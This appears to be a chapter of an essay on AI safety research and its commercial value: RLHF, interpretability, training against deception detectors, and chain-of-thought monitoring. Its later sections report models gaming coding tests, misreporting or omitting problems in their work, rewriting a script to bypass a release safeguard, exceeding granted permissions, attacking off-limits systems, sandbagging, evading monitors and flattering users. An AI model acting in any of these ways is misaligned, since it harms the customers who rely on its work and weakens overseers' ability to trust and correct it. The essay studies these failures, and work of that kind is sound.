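Christiano published his defence about two months after ChatGPT came out. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where the essay appeared, replied that he was very confused by this, because RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and had done as much for capability research as about $10 billion of extra investment.

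Over the following exchange the two men produced several estimates, which measure different things.

| Estimate | Whose | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About $10 billion | Habryka | Extra AI investment caused by ChatGPT |
| 1–2 weeks | Christiano | How much sooner powerful AI arrives if total investment rises by 2–5% |
| 1–4 weeks | Christiano | How much sooner it arrives because OpenAI released ChatGPT |
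| 8–16 weeks | Habryka | The same, by his reckoning |
| A few days | Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 |

Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, including internal spending by companies such as Google. He thought about half of this could vary from year to year, and half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, depended on which products succeeded. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of that amount, which he thought reasonable for the most successful AI product so far. In early February 2023, Reuters reported an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users, faster than any earlier consumer application, and Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half.

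Christiano had at first found the $10 billion "totally unreasonable". If ChatGPT deserved that much credit, so did GPT-3, Google's decisions, better chips and many other things, and together they would explain far more than all the variation there was. He later pointed out an error in this objection. When many independent causes push a total up or down, their squares add up, rather than the effects themselves:

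$$\sigma^2 = N e^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the typical variation in investment, $N$ is the number of causes and $e$ is the size of each one's effect. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, there could be a hundred separate causes that each change it by $10 billion.

Christiano and Habryka had also been defining AI investment differently. Once Christiano saw how broad Habryka's definition was, he was probably willing to agree that ChatGPT had raised investment by 2–5%. He guessed that an increase of this size would bring powerful AI forward by a week or two, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. Habryka thought the new money would go more directly into building AGI than most AI spending does, so he gave it three to five times as much weight. This alone would raise Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks to between three and ten weeks. Habryka also expected the extra investment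 to attract further investment, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race dramatically.

Another reader doubted the starting figure. If four large technology companies had each put $50 billion into AI in 2023, and a third of that had gone to salaries averaging $300,000, each would have needed about 55,000 people working on AI, out of a workforce of 100,000 to 200,000. The reader guessed that all the major companies together had put in $50 billion. An extra $10 billion would be a very large share of that total to credit to a chatbot released five weeks before the year began.

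None of the figures in weeks is an estimate for RLHF, but Habryka credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which on his numbers comes to at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have done about as well without RLHF. His "few days" covers only his own contribution, and comes from what he calls a wild guess that he sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020 (three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days). Dozens of other people worked on these systems, so RLHF as a whole could still have sped up progress by weeks.

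### Would something else have worked as well?

Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users, made it easy to try, and released it to a public that had not noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3. He expected the public to notice by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He thought OpenAI could have produced much the same effect with supervised fine-tuning, by training the model to imitate good conversations. Habryka replied that good conversations are laborious to write, and that imitation gives a developer less control over what a chatbot will say about controversial subjects, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought those chatbots had failed mostly because their underlying models were much weaker.

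Comparing two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 (made with supervised fine-tuning) and text-davinci-003 (made with RLHF), comes close to testing this disagreement. In the direct comparisons Christiano had seen, text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. One user who had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation, while other users attributed most of the excitement about ChatGPT to its free, convenient chat window.

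The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI generally trained each model on the best data it had at the time, so the two may have learned from different data. The supervised model, text-davinci-002, also learned from human ratings, since OpenAI trained it on the outputs that reviewers had scored highest. Some people would call that RLHF too. So even if text-davinci-002 shows that reinforcement learning was unnecessary, it does not show that models could do without human feedback.

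Models' worst answers may also be a better basis for comparison than their average quality. One reader suggested that RLHF does little to improve good answers but much more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely by how bad its worst answers are. On this view, RLHF helped OpenAI commercially by making ChatGPT less likely to embarrass the company. Supporters of the instrumental justification expect safety research to be useful in this way.

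In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, internally named Sydney, to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot soon became notorious for turning hostile towards users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka accepted the guess and concluded from Sydney that the next best method after RLHF produces an "economically unviable" product. ChatGPT had behaved much less disastrously, even though users had spent months trying to provoke it.

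Others were less sure what to conclude from Sydney, the Bing chatbot. Branwen pointed out that it could search the web and that people were planting text online to steer it, a danger that the comparisons between OpenAI's two models did not cover. Another reader blamed careless training, since Sydney often repeated itself while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, which were trained without RLHF, did not. Habryka thought this plausible but offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with supervised training alone, it would still fail far more catastrophically than ChatGPT.

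Even if Branwen guessed correctly, Sydney differed from ChatGPT in several ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of RLHF. Sydney is still evidence against the idea that any well-funded company could easily have made a presentable chatbot without RLHF. But Microsoft released it, which suggests that a lack of RLHF would not have kept chatbots off the market for long.

### Would somebody else have built it?

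Christiano was certain developers would have adopted RLHF eventually, and thought his team had simply done it before it was commercially important. He believed John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Schulman was a specialist in reinforcement learning who had turned to language models after GPT-3, and Christiano expected that Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good without him.

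Habryka did not find Schulman a convincing example, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided working on RLHF if somebody had argued that it would speed up commercial AI. A company with no connection to Christiano's circle would have been a better example. But Habryka believed that no other capability-focused laboratory had set up its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. He overlooked Sparrow, an RLHF-trained chatbot that DeepMind described in September 2022. However, Sparrow was not an independent example, because Irving had helped to develop it after moving from OpenAI. Habryka also recalled, though he admitted he might be misremembering, that Christiano had once cited other developers' lack of interest in RLHF as evidence that it would not matter much commercially.

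One reader objected that if other people would have built RLHF anyway, as Christiano argued, the safety benefits would have come anyway too, and the work made no difference either way. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". That is true of the harm as well as the benefit, because an early start brought forward both the research that builds on RLHF and the products that use it. Much of that research had to wait for larger models, so the early start brought it forward by less than Christiano had hoped.

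He also thought a small acceleration did little harm in 2018, because few people were doing anything to reduce the risks of AI and a lost week meant little lost preparation. He expected most useful safety work to happen once researchers had systems close to the dangerous ones, and a slightly earlier ChatGPT would not necessarily shorten that period. He believed the strongest criticism of his record was that people worried about safety had helped to train large language models at all, whatever they then did with human feedback.

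Christiano wants each RLHF project to show that it addresses an important failure, and he rejects "a vague association between 'RLHF progress' and 'alignment progress'" as a defence of RLHF research in general. A project might get correct answers in fields where human judges can't recognise them, prevent failures too rare to appear in the training data, or fix cases where a model evidently has information that it does not give its users. He would also like researchers to produce small, controlled examples of the worst failures, such as a model that behaves well only until it can seize control of its own reward. A project that only made a chatbot more agreeable would not meet his standard, even though a company might be much more willing to fund it.

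### Interpretability and the decision to publish

A developer can inspect every number inside a language model and still not know why it gave a particular answer. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei compared the goal of interpretability to an MRI scan that would reveal what a model is doing. Researchers look for patterns of internal activity, called features, that correspond to recognisable ideas, and trace how one feature triggers another. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, which combines with the idea of a capital to trigger one for Austin. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, though Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more.

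The safety purpose of interpretability is to catch a model that deceives people, since asking the model whether it is deceptive is unreliable. In one exercise at Anthropic, a team planted a fault in a model, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes in its tasks, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some of them using interpretability tools.

In 2023, interpretability researchers debated whether to keep publishing their findings, because the findings might also help capability work. They thought a finding could improve models directly, give somebody an idea for a better design, or make debugging faster. They knew of no case where a finding had directly improved a model, but they had two examples of design ideas, both inspired by Anthropic's study of induction heads.

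An induction head is a small mechanism that helps a language model continue a pattern. If "Professor Okafor" appears in a text and "Professor" comes up again later, the mechanism finds the earlier "Professor" and makes "Okafor" more likely as the next word. It relies on attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the tokens before it. Attention is powerful but takes a lot of computation on long texts, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

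In December 2022 a paper known as H3, short for "Hungry Hungry Hippos", proposed replacing attention with a state space model, which carries information forward through a text without comparing every pair of tokens. For a text of $n$ tokens the costs grow roughly as

$$\text{attention: } n^2 \qquad\qquad \text{H3: } n \log n$$

When a text doubles from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, attention needs four times as much computation and H3 about 2.2 times as much. The H3 paper cites Anthropic's study as a core motivation, and so does the paper on Hyena, a later design that builds on H3.

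These two papers show that interpretability research influenced people trying to build better models, but not that it improved the best models. Defenders of publication challenged critics to name one leading advance that had depended on interpretability, and the most likely answer anyone gave was Hyena, if it worked as well as promised. One of the people who had laid out the concerns about publishing said that, as far as he knew, no design inspired by interpretability had contributed to a leading model by then. Extra structure built into neural networks usually loses its advantage as models grow.

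*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes the idea that studying models' insides has achieved little. It cites long and careful work on attention, including work on "attention sinks", tokens that receive a lot of attention even when they mean little. This work led to many fundamental improvements in models. Much of it was informal, guided by intuition and trial and error, unlike the highly structured analysis that most people now mean by interpretability. The claim that interpretability has had almost no effect on capability is therefore plausible for the narrow field that safety researchers built, but much less so for the general practice of looking inside models.

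The small effect of past interpretability papers on capability may also be a poor guide to the effect of a future breakthrough. Some participants in the 2023 debate thought interpretability had not helped capability because it was not yet good enough to help anything, including alignment. One of them guessed that reliably detecting deception would require researchers to understand language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training. People with that much understanding could probably also design far better models.

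Critics also argued that most uses of any general discovery will be capability uses, because far more people work on capability than on alignment and capability is easier to improve. But if capability is easy to improve, its researchers already have many ways to make progress, and one more may hardly speed them up. Alignment researchers have few promising approaches, so the same discovery could make a much greater difference to them, even if fewer people use it for alignment.

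Most participants wanted something between full publication and silence. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute favoured a large community that would share results freely among its members, who would promise not to use them to advance capability. Others suggested showing the riskiest work to a few trusted colleagues first, and sending only safer findings to conferences, where most readers care more about capability. One critic wanted researchers to study narrow subjects, such as a model's values, whose findings, if used at all, would probably be used for alignment. Another researcher replied that broad research is more likely to uncover problems that nobody has thought to look for.

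Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought that secrecy would do more damage than publication because the young field needed newcomers, including academics interested in capability. He considered "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard for it. He cared more about which research people admired, and said he would be sad if the field gave the highest status to work that made models better. A field that justifies itself by its usefulness to capability development is in danger of doing so, because a rising score is easier to show a sponsor than an explanation of how a model works.

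### Interpretability as a business

By 2025 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was making the commercial case for interpretability. He observed that banks and other firms avoid AI in some high-stakes work because they can't set limits on the mistakes it might make. In mortgage lending the obstacle can be legal, since lenders must explain their decisions. He announced that Anthropic would try to use interpretability "to create a unique advantage" in industries that need explanations, and told competitors who disliked the idea to invest in interpretability too. This is a clear example of the race to the top, because rivals would have to match Anthropic's safety work to compete.

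Most of Amodei's essay argues for interpretability directly. He considers it "basically unacceptable" for people to know so little about systems that may soon be central to the economy and national security. He would bet that interpretability will provide a reliable way to diagnose problems in AI models within five to ten years, but he thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore set a goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, and it invests in interpretability start-ups.

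Commercial demand would fund only part of that programme. A lender needs to know why a model rejected an applicant, and both the applicant and a regulator can ask for an explanation. Finding out whether a model would deceive its developers in some future situation is much harder, and no customer is asking for it. The two tasks need some of the same tools, so income from the first could fund the second. But a company could meet its legal duty to explain decisions with methods that reveal nothing about deception.

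Goodfire, a company founded to develop and apply interpretability, raised $150 million in early 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with two of its leading researchers. The sum shows how much investors expect from the market for interpretability. Goodfire presents its tools partly as a way to find faults before customers do. Before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, expert testers had said that the model felt "off". Goodfire argues that good debugging tools might have helped OpenAI find the cause before the release. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this claim, but the fault harmed users and embarrassed OpenAI, so both safety and usefulness to the developer would justify finding it.

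Goodfire also wants to use interpretability during training. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, which it published in February 2026, gives the example of a model learning from arithmetic problems solved in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary training teaches the model both to calculate better and to talk like a pirate. Goodfire would work out which features each training example is about to strengthen, label them in plain language, and allow only the changes the developer wants. Blocking the pirate features is not enough, because the model learns the same habit another way. Goodfire says other methods avoid this problem, though so far they mostly control fairly simple behaviour.

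Goodfire expects the approach to help models learn more from each piece of feedback, which would improve capability, and to let developers stop models from picking up bad habits that nobody noticed in the data, which would improve alignment. If it works, it would be a strong example of safety research that can be justified by its usefulness to capability development.

### Training against the detector

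The main objection to such methods, given in a footnote to Amodei's essay, is that a model trained to satisfy an interpretability tool may learn to pass the tool's checks without becoming better aligned. Amodei wants interpretability to serve as an independent test of alignment, like the test questions that developers normally keep out of training so that a model cannot pass by memorising the answers. Even repeated checks during one training run gradually weaken the test, because developers keep adjusting the training in response to the results. Some safety researchers call training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique".

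A made-up example shows how training models against a deception detector could make the detector less useful. Suppose that 20 of 100 models are deceptive, and that a detector catches 18 of them and never flags an honest one. If the developers discard those 18, 2 of the remaining 82 models are deceptive. Now suppose that they instead keep all 100 and train the 18 until the detector no longer flags them. If half become honest and half learn to hide their deception, 11 of the 100 are still deceptive. This is an improvement on the original 20, and the developers haven't had to discard any models. But the detector now flags no models, so it misses 11 deceptive ones instead of 2.

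Goodfire acknowledges the problem and responds with an experiment on hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. Its researchers used a probe, a small program that estimates from a model's internal activity whether a statement is made up. They rewarded the model for avoiding statements the probe flagged. The probe read a copy of the model that stayed fixed during training, so the model being trained could improve its score only by changing what it wrote, not by rearranging its internal activity. Goodfire reports that this reduced hallucinations and kept working through billions of tokens of training. The probe could also still detect hallucinations in the trained model, which surprised the researchers.

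That evidence is encouraging, but it covers only one fault in one kind of training. Deception may be a harder case, because a model with information about what its overseers look for has an incentive to fool them. Goodfire also suggests using faster tools during training and keeping slower, more thorough ones for the final test. It acknowledges that this is still hypothetical and that the separation is limited, because the most successful tools share an assumption about how models store ideas, and a model that learned to evade one might evade others.

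*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, by a researcher who leads a team at Google DeepMind, defends this research but does not claim that developers should already use the method. The author argues that every training method rewards an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that nobody has shown internal activity to be a worse stand-in than a model's answers. Some aims may be easier to specify using internals, such as that a model should not behave well only because it knows someone is watching. The author is also unsure that there is much of a test for such training to spoil, since no lie detector for models is yet good enough for the author to trust.

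Some training methods are likely to damage a detector more than others. The DeepMind author worries most about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, because a model trained against one new probe after another may end up with internal activity that no probe can read. Using a probe's score only as a reward is less worrying, because the score doesn't show exactly which internal changes would have fooled the probe. The author also guesses that training for pure capability does less harm to safety checks than training for safety does. Penalising a model for signs of deception can teach it to hide them, while there is no particular reason for training on tidier code to have that effect. If this is right, commercial uses of interpretability may threaten its value as a test less than some well-meant safety uses do.

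Critics replied that the objection applies to anything developers train on, not just internal activity, because they always need another check that they haven't trained on. They argued that developers who train on a model's answers can still read its reasoning, and those who train on the reasoning can still look inside the model, but those who also train on its internal activity have nothing left to examine. The DeepMind author answered that interpretability includes many techniques, and that a more powerful tool may still work on a model that escapes a simple probe.

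They also disagreed about how companies would behave. The author expected developers to change their training systems only for a large gain, because the systems are delicate and mistakes are expensive. Another participant thought the necessary changes would take a few days at most. One critic feared that if a method seemed to stop models from cheating on their tasks, a costly fault for any developer, companies would adopt it unless somebody first proved that it hid the cheating instead of removing it. The author thought outsiders could easily run such a study, and would probably give it to a junior researcher.

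Goodfire's valuation made some critics suspicious because they couldn't see how the company would earn more than a billion dollars in future profit without helping leading developers train their models. The DeepMind author doubted that this was the company's main plan. There are only about five such developers, and the author guessed that each could rediscover the methods for less than $25 million. Companies that adapt freely available models to their own needs would make better customers, because there are many more of them and they have less expertise. They also have less reason to keep a deception detector in reserve.

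## Deployed systems where product value and safety agree and where they part

Goodfire's valuation reflects what investors hope customers will pay for. Deployed models show how customer demand has affected safety so far, because developers must decide before each launch which faults to fix, and sometimes must explain afterwards why they missed one. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of several such decisions since 2025.

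### Coding models that cheat on their tests

Developers train coding models partly by rewarding them for programs that pass automatic tests, and a model can earn that reward without solving the problem. Suppose a customer supplies 20 tests for a program that calculates delivery dates, and the model's first attempt passes 18. The model could look for the mistake, or it could add a few lines that recognise the two failing orders and return the expected dates. With those lines added, all 20 tests pass, and the customer discovers the mistake when real orders arrive late. This is reward hacking, which was also one of DeepSeek's reasons for abandoning process reward models.

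The case for justifying safety research by its usefulness to capability development is very strong when a coding model games tests and misreports the results. A customer who paid for working code may switch to a rival whose model cheats less, so the developer has a commercial reason to fix the problem. Safety researchers also want it fixed, because a model that cheats on a customer's tests might do the same on a safety test.

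Developers report on such faults in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On coding tasks chosen to tempt a model into dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra, for example by reporting checks it had not run. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't available, Sol failed to admit this about ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI also took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work, had each model produce the next step with simulated tools, and used an automatic monitor to flag misbehaviour. The monitor flagged Astra less often than Sol for both reward hacking and deception.

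| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or unauthorised results in office tasks, with the usual instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Trying to get round a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking an off-limits system when stuck on a security exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Mild misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

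The security exercise should interest supporters of the instrumental justification most. OpenAI took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark, in which a model has to break into an authorised target, and planted a second answer in a nearby system that was off limits. It designed the exercise after its agents, working on similar problems, broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to resemble the exercise, but it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere in training. Astra left the planted answer alone every time. Penalising such behaviour, which customers would gladly pay for, apparently also produced restraint in a situation few of them will ever face.

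The UK AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result from a different security exercise. According to Financial Express, Astra completed a simulated attack on outside software projects in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Telling Astra that anything not listed was out of bounds reduced completed attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Astra sometimes recognised that the setting was simulated, so it might have behaved differently with real targets. Even so, the restraint it learned from OpenAI's training evidently did not extend to every unauthorised shortcut.

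### Cheating that customers would not notice

Customers complain when cheating leaves them with broken code, but they have less reason to complain when misbehaviour gets them what they asked for. In OpenAI's simulated coding work, one user asked Astra to release emergency changes directly. When a safeguard blocked the release, Astra rewrote the release script to allow an exception and tried again. Another user wanted an hourly helper to repair failing code checks, and Astra built one with much broader permissions than the job required, without asking. Either user could have been satisfied with the result. Astra also received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials, although it received fewer flags overall.

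A model can also omit problems when it reports on its work. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model. Their system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes both as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is even harder to spot, because a customer who gets a mediocre answer will assume the model can do no better. OpenAI warns that its own staff would have trouble telling sandbagging from inability by a model's actions alone, for instance if the model were helping with safety research.

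Suppose a model cheats in 100 of every 10,000 tasks, and customers notice 90 of those cases. The developer eliminates 80 of the 90. Complaints fall by 89%, and the developer can honestly report a large improvement. But 20 cases remain, and customers notice only half of them. A developer guided by complaints would see little left to fix, while a safety researcher would be most worried about the 10 cases nobody has noticed. In this example, commercial pressure leads the developer to remove most of the cheating but not to search for the hidden cases.

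### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Customer complaints at least push a developer to fix broken code, but in April 2025 customer approval pushed OpenAI towards sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval. On April 24 and 25, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered people. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which raised concerns about mental health and risky behaviour.

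OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. One update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked good alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

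In a made-up example, a user asks a chatbot whether to leave a steady job to sell a doubtful invention. A frank answer scores 8 on the main reward signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the reward and user approval for the rest, the frank answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If the main signal counts for 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, and training makes flattery more likely even if nobody at the company wants a flattering chatbot.

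This was a version of RLHF in which customers provided some of the judgements by rating replies to their own questions, whereas InstructGPT used paid contractors. A customer has little reason to mark down a pleasant reply that may do harm months later.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. It launched the update because of the good test results and user feedback, despite the testers' unease, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

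OpenAI watched the new version for two days and decided by Sunday, April 27, that its behaviour was not good enough. That night the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Supporters of the instrumental justification can argue that safety conflicted only with a short-sighted idea of product value. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The model's flattery also embarrassed OpenAI enough that it acted within days. But this flattery was crude, and people noticed it over a weekend. A milder kind might please users for years, and a measure of long-term satisfaction could have trouble distinguishing a chatbot that helps people from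 one they merely depend on.

As another remedy, OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. A company that keeps such a promise is acting on the direct justification, because it gives up a version its customers prefer in order to protect them from harm.

### Readable reasoning as a by-product

When reasoning models first appeared, developers could make a product better and safer at the same time. The chain of thought that helps a model such as o1 solve harder problems also lets overseers see what the model is doing. Chain-of-thought monitorability is the extent to which they can see this. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described it as a new and "fragile" opportunity for AI safety. The paper's dozens of co-authors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic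 and Google DeepMind.

The opportunity comes from the design of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all leading models. To produce a token, a transformer passes information up through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it down as a token and then reads it. Long chains of reasoning therefore have to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. If a model could do five dependent steps internally and a plan required forty, it would have to write down at least seven intermediate results.

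Reasoning models normally write out their reasoning in ordinary language because they learn from so much human writing. Developers also reward them mainly for their final answers, so the models have no direct incentive to make their reasoning look innocent. Models about to cheat have written things like "Let's hack", so a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch cheating that customers would miss. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring a model's reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone.

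*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examines how reinforcement learning affects monitorability, and its title expresses the appeal. Developers wanted models that reasoned better, and also got a way to supervise them without an alignment tax. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 paper, cites RLHF and chain-of-thought monitoring in *An Alien Mind* (2026) as "great examples" of alignment progress that was intertwined with general AI progress. His account of reasoning models also supports the reverse claim, that work on capability can give safety researchers new tools.

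Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity fragile because ordinary development decisions could end it. Developers might reward the reasoning itself, as process supervision does, or train it to be shorter or more polite, which could stop it from reflecting how the model reached its decisions. Even training the final answers to look good might affect the reasoning, since many of the same parameters produce both. Much more reinforcement learning could lead models away from readable language, because so little of that training involves human writing. New designs might also let models do more of their reasoning internally. A company could have good commercial reasons for any of these changes, such as the lower cost of running a model with shorter reasoning.

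The paper asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and take them into account when deciding what to train and release. It also said that a developer might reasonably accept some loss of monitorability, for example if process supervision made a model much better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor.

OpenAI tried to preserve monitorability by not rewarding the reasoning process. It also hid the chain of thought from users when it released o1-preview. Pachocki explains that this was mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to look presentable, and secondarily to stop other developers from training their models on it. Hiding the reasoning protected monitorability from one commercial pressure, but it also removed a possible commercial incentive to keep the reasoning readable. Customers who never see the reasoning can't tell whether it is readable, so they can't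 favour a developer who keeps it that way. DeepSeek, by contrast, kept R1's reasoning readable to please its users.

OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally broken the rule by rewarding the reasoning of several models during training. After an investigation, it concluded that this was unlikely to have done much damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have justified.

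In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor and that the models struggled to control it. Its researchers and their academic partners had tested this control by giving models harmless instructions about how to reason, such as to think through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". A model that can't shape its reasoning when asked is less likely to be able to disguise it, so failing this test is a good sign for safety. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a success rate of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking on long passages of reasoning. Reinforcement learning had reduced models' ability to control their reasoning more than tenfold, so the training that made them better at reasoning also seemed to make their reasoning more trustworthy.

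### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "our most aligned model" at launch but reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in the system card. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about that reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. This ability now grew during reinforcement learning, whereas it had previously shrunk.

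Control over reasoning is only a warning sign, so OpenAI also measured monitorability directly. A second model, acting as the monitor, read records of Astra's work and answered questions about it, such as whether Astra had tried to cheat. OpenAI scored the monitor with a measure that multiplies two rates:

$$\text{score} = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

TPR is the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches, and TNR is the share of innocent work it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and clears 90% of innocent work scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the misbehaviour but scores zero, because it clears nothing.

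The monitor generally scored lower on Astra than on Sol when it read the reasoning, with or without the actions, but it scored higher on Astra when it read only the actions. Most of the decline came from Astra writing less, and the gap narrowed when Astra reasoned at greater length. Astra could also do much more without writing any reasoning. Estimates by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it could manage this way had grown about tenfold, although some of the test problems may have been in its training data.

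One of the tests used impossible coding tasks to see whether a monitor could spot reward hacking. Sol more often wrote openly that it was bypassing a restriction, while Astra tended to describe its workarounds as normal programming. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but descriptions like Astra's make cheating on tests harder to find once the obvious cases are gone. Customers and safety researchers both want this fault fixed.

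When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, Astra sometimes succeeded, and it could underperform on purpose without a specialised monitor noticing. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent text. A monitor that had access to both reasoning and actions, and was tuned to catch as much sabotage as possible, missed almost none.

OpenAI justified the release on the grounds that Astra was better aligned, but it had measured part of that improvement by reading Astra's reasoning. In the simulated coding work, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. If it caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, the true totals would be about 91 and 85, and most of the improvement would disappear. These detection rates are invented, and the real ones may differ much less. Tests based on what a model did,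 such as the planted answer in the security exercise, don't have this weakness.

Those tests have a different weakness, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Apollo concluded that, with so little time for testing, the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. In OpenAI's coding simulation, however, the fall in serious flags was about as large when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test.

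### The dispute over Astra's design

Some critics blamed the model's design. TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra* reported concern about "recurrent depth", a technique in which a model runs information through some of its layers several times before it writes the next token. This adds reasoning steps that nobody can read, one of the dangers described in the 2025 paper. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) attributes the claim that Astra uses this design to the news site The Information and qualifies it with "reportedly".

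OpenAI's claim in the system card is narrower. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it, and quite confident that design changes did not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It was still looking for the cause. Its statement about design does not mention Astra's ability to work without written reasoning, which recurrent depth would be most likely to improve. The critics could therefore be right about part of the decline even if OpenAI's statement is correct.

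Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki helped write the paper recommending that developers report on monitorability, and that under the EU's code of practice such a report now goes to the European AI Office. OpenAI published the unfavourable results, as the paper had recommended. Even as monitoring became less reliable, OpenAI also began monitoring all external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes a significant amount of computing.

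### Why better models are harder to monitor

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (November 2026) studies the effects of pretraining, model design, reinforcement learning and training on model-written data. It measures monitorability indirectly, by how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. Better pretraining and some design changes improved what models could do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase models' control over the reasoning they write.

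The study measures the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at position $i$, its perplexity over $N$ tokens is

$$(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N)^{-1/N}$$

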